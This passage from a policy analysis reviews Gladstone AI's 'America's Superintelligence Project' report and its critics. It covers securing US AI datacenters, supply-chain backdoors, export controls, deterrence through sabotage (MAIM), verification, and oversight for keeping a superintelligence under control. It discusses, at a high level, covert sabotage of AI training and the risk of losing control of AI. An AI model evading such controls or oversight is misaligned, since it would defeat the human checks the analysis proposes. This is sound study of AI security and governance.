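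The MegaRAC flaw also complicates the report's advice. Harris and Harris worry mainly about ASPEED's dominance of the market and want a securely sourced, American-made replacement for its chips. They add that ASPEED has begun using processor designs that have had little security testing. But MegaRAC is firmware from AMI, an American company, and a new American chip running it would have had the same flaw. Their less prominent suggestion, that suppliers should also diversify their firmware, would have been more useful here.

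The evidence for doctored transformers is weaker. Harris and Harris say that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics, and link to a story by CBN, the Christian Broadcasting Network. The allegation probably goes back to a single transformer made by the Chinese company JSHP. When it arrived in Houston in 2019, federal officials sent it to Sandia National Laboratories instead of the Colorado substation it was meant for. A former National Security Council official later said that inspectors had found hardware that would let somebody in China switch the transformer off.

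He may have been in a position to know, but a published technical examination would be much better evidence. It could show which part was tampered with and whether an ordinary monitoring device might explain what the inspectors saw. A transformer's core and windings contain no computer, so a remote switch would have to be in the attached electronics, which the owner might be able to replace without replacing the transformer.

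One confirmed back door would also be little evidence of how common they are. The report's claim that the "overwhelming majority" of transformer substations contain Chinese components could be true even if most of the transformers came from elsewhere, since a substation with one Chinese sensor would count. Estimating the risk would require knowing which Chinese parts can receive commands and what they can disconnect, not just the value of Chinese imports.

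### Delays and other predictions

Delivery times were already rising sharply when the report predicted that deliveries of Chinese parts would slow "mysteriously". The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which the report links to, put the average wait for a power transformer at about 120 weeks in 2024, up from about 50 in 2021. Surging demand and a shortage of factories could explain further delays, and tariffs have since given manufacturers another reason to send their goods elsewhere.

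Comparing orders for the same part from the same Chinese factory would be a better test for deliberate diversion than the length of the queue. Diversion would become a plausible explanation if American AI companies waited longer than Chinese or European customers who ordered at the same time and offered a similar price.

Lab insiders told the brothers that AI had written as much as half of their lab's codebase by February 2025, and they expected the share to reach 75% by the end of the year. The brothers don't name the lab, so outsiders can't check the exact figure. The figure also depends on whether the insiders counted all the lab's code or only new code, because older code written by people would lower the share. The insiders were right at least about the direction, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

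Harris and Harris also reported a belief in Silicon Valley that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away, and called the belief "well-founded". That would have meant by April 2026. Lohn's testimony that month suggests that progress was fast but uneven. An AI system from the company XBow had found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a leading bug-hunting scoreboard. Software maintainers were receiving more reports than they could handle, and some had stopped paying for new ones. AI could help write the repairs, but the hard part was installing them on working systems without causing a crash.

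The belief was close to correct for writing code and finding bugs, but a year was probably too short for all of software engineering, which includes deciding what to build and keeping it running. An error of a year or two would not much weaken the brothers' case for starting early on secure datacenters.

### Chinese money and environmental lawsuits

Former counterintelligence and special operations personnel told Harris and Harris that Chinese entities fund American environmental groups and use them to delay datacenters through lawsuits. The money supposedly passes through intermediaries, so the groups generally don't know where it comes from. The passage on this claim names no group, lawsuit or sum of money.

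"America's Superintelligence Project" links to a Fox News story about a group with ties to the Chinese Communist Party that, according to tax filings, funded climate initiatives in the United States. Tax filings can be good evidence that a grant was made. But supporting the claim about datacenters would also require tracing the money to an organisation that sued one, and showing that the funder wanted the lawsuit or that it would not have happened without the money. A foundation that pays for climate research may have no influence over another group's lawsuits.

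The claim is also hard to disprove. If the groups don't know they are receiving Chinese money, their denials are weak evidence against the claim, and so would be the absence of China from their accounts. Investigators who can demand bank records could test it, but most readers can't.

Many opponents have their own reasons to object. The report links to a CNBC story from August 2024 in which critics accused Elon Musk's company xAI of worsening Memphis's smog with unauthorised gas turbines. People who live near such turbines have reason to object without any foreign sponsor. State officials told the brothers that environmental litigation was a serious bottleneck, which could be true whoever funds it. The brothers' argument for faster court decisions rests on the delays and does not depend on the allegation about China.

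## The recommendations and the dispute over them

### The strategic argument

Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officers to Energy Department staff, agreed that the electricity use of a cluster large enough for superintelligence would reveal its existence. Splitting the cluster between several states would not help much, because intelligence specialists thought the fibre-optic links between the sites would be too easy to attack. Harris and Harris conclude that China would know about the project from the beginning, and they expect it to speed up its own work, steal from the American project and sabotage it.

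"America's Superintelligence Project" cites a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, which China announced in January 2025, as evidence that China is serious. The investment was worth about $137 billion at the market exchange rate, but the report puts it at $275 billion to reflect lower prices in China. That adjustment makes sense for buildings and salaries but overstates how many imported chips the money could buy.

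"America's Superintelligence Project" concludes that the United States has no real lead until it secures its AI labs. American intelligence agencies cannot legally spy on American companies, but China's agencies face no such limit, so a discovery at a private lab might help the Chinese military before it helped the American one.

They concede that a victim with more chips could keep some advantage after a theft, which weakens this conclusion, and they recommend maintaining a decisive lead in chips for that reason. If one country can run ten times as many copies of a model as its rival, and the copies do AI research, it should also reach the next model sooner, so the rival would have to keep stealing to keep up.

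Extra chips would matter less if a few copies of the model were enough to design a decisive weapon, and would not matter at all if an attacker had disabled the datacenters that housed them. The United States might therefore keep its lead after a theft alone, but lose it if the attacker also sabotaged its datacenters.

"America's Superintelligence Project" recommends that the United States delay China's progress and secure its own research before pushing ahead. A longer lead would give researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Edouard Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that a country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but that speeding up leaves less time to solve the control problem. The Harris brothers accept that interfering with China's projects could escalate, but argue that any American company approaching superintelligence would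 provoke China anyway.

This order would be hard to follow in practice. SL4 and SL5 would take so long to reach that putting security first could mean holding back the most advanced research for years. Harris and Harris don't ask the labs to do that. They say the race is already on, and that falling behind because of burdensome security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft.

### Measures for existing labs and new datacenters

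Most of the recommendations do not depend on a national project. Companies designing datacenters would hire people who have carried out sabotage for a government and ask them to look for weaknesses in the plans. The government would also pay for small prototypes that testers could attack and engineers could quickly improve, starting with a single chip or a group of eight on a simulated network. The authors expect some of these experiments to fail.

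"America's Superintelligence Project" recommends that intelligence agencies brief the labs regularly on threats and declassify useful information faster. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, would work directly on the labs' cybersecurity. The report also calls for replacing ASPEED's BMCs with a simple chip that is easy to inspect, supported by the Pentagon's research agency and guaranteed government purchases.

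They also want the United States to make more of its own transformers, cooling equipment and other parts. They identify packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as the main bottleneck for AI chips. They calculate that TSMC's factory in Arizona could make about 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. But TSMC could package only about 11 million a year, almost all of them in Taiwan. A packaging plant planned for Arizona would not be finished until 2028, when it would provide about a tenth of the capacity TSMC was aiming for. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could therefore cut off most of the supply of finished chips even if the Arizona factory kept running.

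Intel already had some packaging capacity in North America, and the authors suggest purchase guarantees to expand it. They concede that new factories would matter less if superintelligence arrived within about two years, because the United States probably already had enough chips to train it.

### A national project

A new facility would be far from any city, so that spies would find it harder to blend in and an attack would kill fewer people. Engineers would shield it to contain emissions and use fibre-optic cables instead of copper where possible.

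Investigators would check employees' relatives and travel histories, monitor their communications and inspect their phones and laptops. Harris and Harris consider the government's clearance process too slow and want private companies to do the checks, using sources such as advertising data from phones. Harris and Harris also want to expand a programme that helps national laboratories hire foreigners. They admit that some researchers would refuse these conditions, but suspect that many of the best would accept them to avoid being left behind.

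The electricity would come from natural gas. Energy specialists told the authors that a plant of several hundred megawatts took five to seven years to set up, but could be ready in just over two if permits and supplies weren't delayed. The authors think a site exempt from environmental rules could quickly have 3 to 5 gigawatts, enough for about two million H100s. Energy Department officials had told them that no single site could get more than one gigawatt within the next couple of years. The authors guess that the officials were considering only low-carbon power, and say that people installing gas turbines confirmed the higher figure. But they also report that turbines were sold out, and that a White House official had found exemptions from environmental rules legally difficult.

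The Energy Department would supervise the project because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. Private companies would run it from day to day, since most of the specialists the authors consulted, including some in government, thought the government would run it badly. Investors would pay for much of the AI development and earn money from any models the project could safely sell, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight. Private funding would spare Congress an enormous bill, but it would also give investors a reason to press for early sales, and the authors blame commercial pressure for much of the labs' poor security.

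### Control of the AI and of its owners

AI researchers typically gave Harris and Harris estimates of between 10% and 80% for the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. These are personal judgements, and the researchers disagree widely, but even a 10% chance would be an extraordinary risk for a government to take. Harris and Harris are nevertheless optimistic that a project could solve the problem "well enough".

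"America's Superintelligence Project" recommends that leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control should each have to approve dangerous training runs. A full-time officer with technical expertise would assess the risk of losing control of the AI, report directly to the project's leadership and have some authority over development. Researchers who disagreed with their managers would have legal protection if they warned the leadership. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, because dozens of people in the labs and in government had complained that lab policy teams filtered what officials heard.

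If the project could control its AI, the few people in charge might use it to escape democratic restraints. "America's Superintelligence Project" bases a partial solution on how nuclear weapons are controlled. Specialists told its authors that some commanders can launch without waiting for the president, subject to other checks. A superintelligence project might likewise let operators make urgent, narrow decisions and reserve larger ones for people accountable to voters. The comparison is limited because someone using an AI can ask it for almost anything, while a missile crew has only a few choices. Among other safeguards, the report proposes that nobody be allowed to use a highly persuasive model alone.

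"America's Superintelligence Project" doesn't settle how many people should have to approve a major decision. A small group would make secrecy easier, but a larger one would better protect against abuse. The report also recommends that the project be able to halt after a serious breach or if controlling the AI looks too difficult, but its leaders would have to decide while fearing that China would carry on.

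### Measures against China

American export controls rely heavily on lists of companies barred from buying certain technology. Harris and Harris would replace them with lists of approved buyers, because a banned company can buy through a new subsidiary. They also point to a loophole in a January 2025 rule that limited some countries to 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. Thirty orders of 1,699 chips would have totaled 50,970, and none would have counted toward the limit.

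"America's Superintelligence Project" recommends offensive operations against Chinese AI projects "from day one". Experienced operators told Gladstone that nobody knows whether a capability works until someone has used it against an adversary. Even if they are right, using one against a nuclear-armed rival could start the conflict that the US project is supposed to survive. Gladstone redacted most of the details, so readers can't judge how well the operations would work or how China might respond.

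### What has happened since

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is separate from Gladstone's 2024 report of the same name, included several similar measures. It called for technical standards for high-security datacenters, faster environmental permits for datacenters, and government help in protecting AI developers from hackers and insiders.

In June 2025, members of the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to write a "playbook" for defending AI. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced their own version that November, FedScoop reported. Neither bill had become law by early 2026, according to the bills' entries in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025; *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025).

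But Congress had already put the main idea into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025. Section 6601 requires the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the section applies mainly to the government, so companies may be free to ignore the guidance. Section 1513 should have more effect on companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that section orders cyber and physical security standards that will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

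Outside government, security specialists in the SL5 Task Force have been working out what the highest security level would require in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which makes it harder to steal a large file unnoticed. It did not design these protections to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Washington has moved away from the export policy that "America's Superintelligence Project" favors by allowing China to buy some American chips.

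Others were already calling for many of these measures, so their overlap with Gladstone's recommendations is not evidence that the report led to them.

### Security without a Manhattan Project

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts the report's findings but doubts that the United States needs a full Manhattan Project. Arnold, who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, was responding partly to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs should have to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does not stop spies.

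He would base the rules on each model's risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them and disclose safety information, while the state enforced secrecy about weights and new algorithms. The most dangerous models would require government-audited datacenters and staff with security clearances.

This would spare most companies the cost of defending themselves against foreign intelligence services. But a developer may not know how dangerous a model is until after training it, when a spy could already have copied it. Regulators would therefore have to predict the risk early enough for someone to build a secure datacenter, and some of the abilities that Arnold would use to classify models, such as strategic planning, are hard to predict.

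Arnold is also more certain than the brothers about some of the threats. He writes that attackers have much stronger methods than the power-use method the brothers saw demonstrated. The brothers say only that it is "plausible" that some states can steal weights through emissions.

### Protection and the risk of attack

A few months before the report came out, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accepted, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On these assumptions, an American project would threaten China's survival, because it could make China's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. The project would help China keep pace if China could steal the technology, and would give China a reason to attack before it was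 finished if security prevented theft.

This is a serious difficulty for Harris and Harris, because the secure lead they want is what would alarm China most. Katzke and Futerman think China might hold off if it believed it could still win, but the race would then be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, which would threaten the supply of chips.

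The brothers expect sabotage too, and would discourage it by making attacks traceable and threatening to retaliate. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris compared the major powers to Chicago gangs that respect each other's territory because they fear revenge. Such threats might deter China from a cheap, opportunistic attack, but they would be less likely to deter a government that believed its survival was at stake.

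Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see an advantage in vulnerable datacenters. If every major power can sabotage its rivals' AI projects, none can expect a bid for monopoly to succeed. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A country might start by spying on a rival's project and secretly interfering with its training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on datacenters or wider hostilities.

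They therefore oppose fortifying large datacenters and suggest that countries agree not to, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also doubt that fortification would work. Burying a datacenter could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the datacenter would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

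Edouard Harris praised the paper for recognising that a country might have to disrupt its rivals' projects. But he said intelligence specialists doubted anyone could build a datacenter that only states could sabotage, because states train and equip some non-state attackers.

His objection is persuasive for covert attacks but not for missiles. Operators could install the add-ons that block the $20,000 attack and still leave a datacenter exposed to a missile, so the two proposals are partly compatible. But a government determined to stop a project would then have fewer ways to do so quietly, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't have to bomb anything.

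### Cooperation and verification

Nathan Labenz told the brothers on The Cognitive Revolution that he had read their report more as a warning than as a manual. He said there were so many weaknesses to fix, and fixing them would compromise so many American values, that he would rather try to rebuild trust with China. He admitted this might be naive, but thought people had a better chance of finding common ground with each other than of controlling a hastily built superintelligence. Jeremie Harris replied that other readers had asked why the brothers were telling people to start a project, and his brother called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test".

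Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue for cooperation. They think superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

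Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. This illustrates the claim that countries could cooperate without perfect verification if they feared a race enough, which appears in a shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

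But if racing alone were worth 11 points instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *p*. So the result depends on whether governments believe that winning the race would be worse for them than having no race. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that might race anyway, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to examine how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

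Harris and Harris reply that no agreement with China is possible unless the United States can verify it by technical means. They write that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. Their reasons include China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up and Russia's violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty only partly supports their argument, because the two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it before Russia began cheating, which the United States eventually detected.

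The verification described in "America's Superintelligence Project" would use AI chips in tamper-proof casings, with a built-in processor to check what the chips were doing. This technology did not exist when Gladstone AI wrote the report, and the company expected it to take years to develop. Edouard Harris said the people he had consulted were not optimistic that a casing could resist a state in full possession of it. He would still spend "a few billion bucks" on the research in case it worked.

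The brothers say an American cluster uses too much electricity to hide from China. If so, a Chinese cluster should be difficult to hide from the United States, which suggests a less demanding method of monitoring. AI Frontiers proposes monitoring energy use and construction, along with outside audits and checks built into chips. Electricity use can reveal a large datacenter, but not whether it is training a superintelligence or serving ordinary customers. Jeremie Harris also called America's ability to monitor Chinese AI "really terrible". A limit on the size of datacenters would be easier to check than a ban on particular kinds of training, but both countries would have to give up a lot of ordinary AI business to comply.
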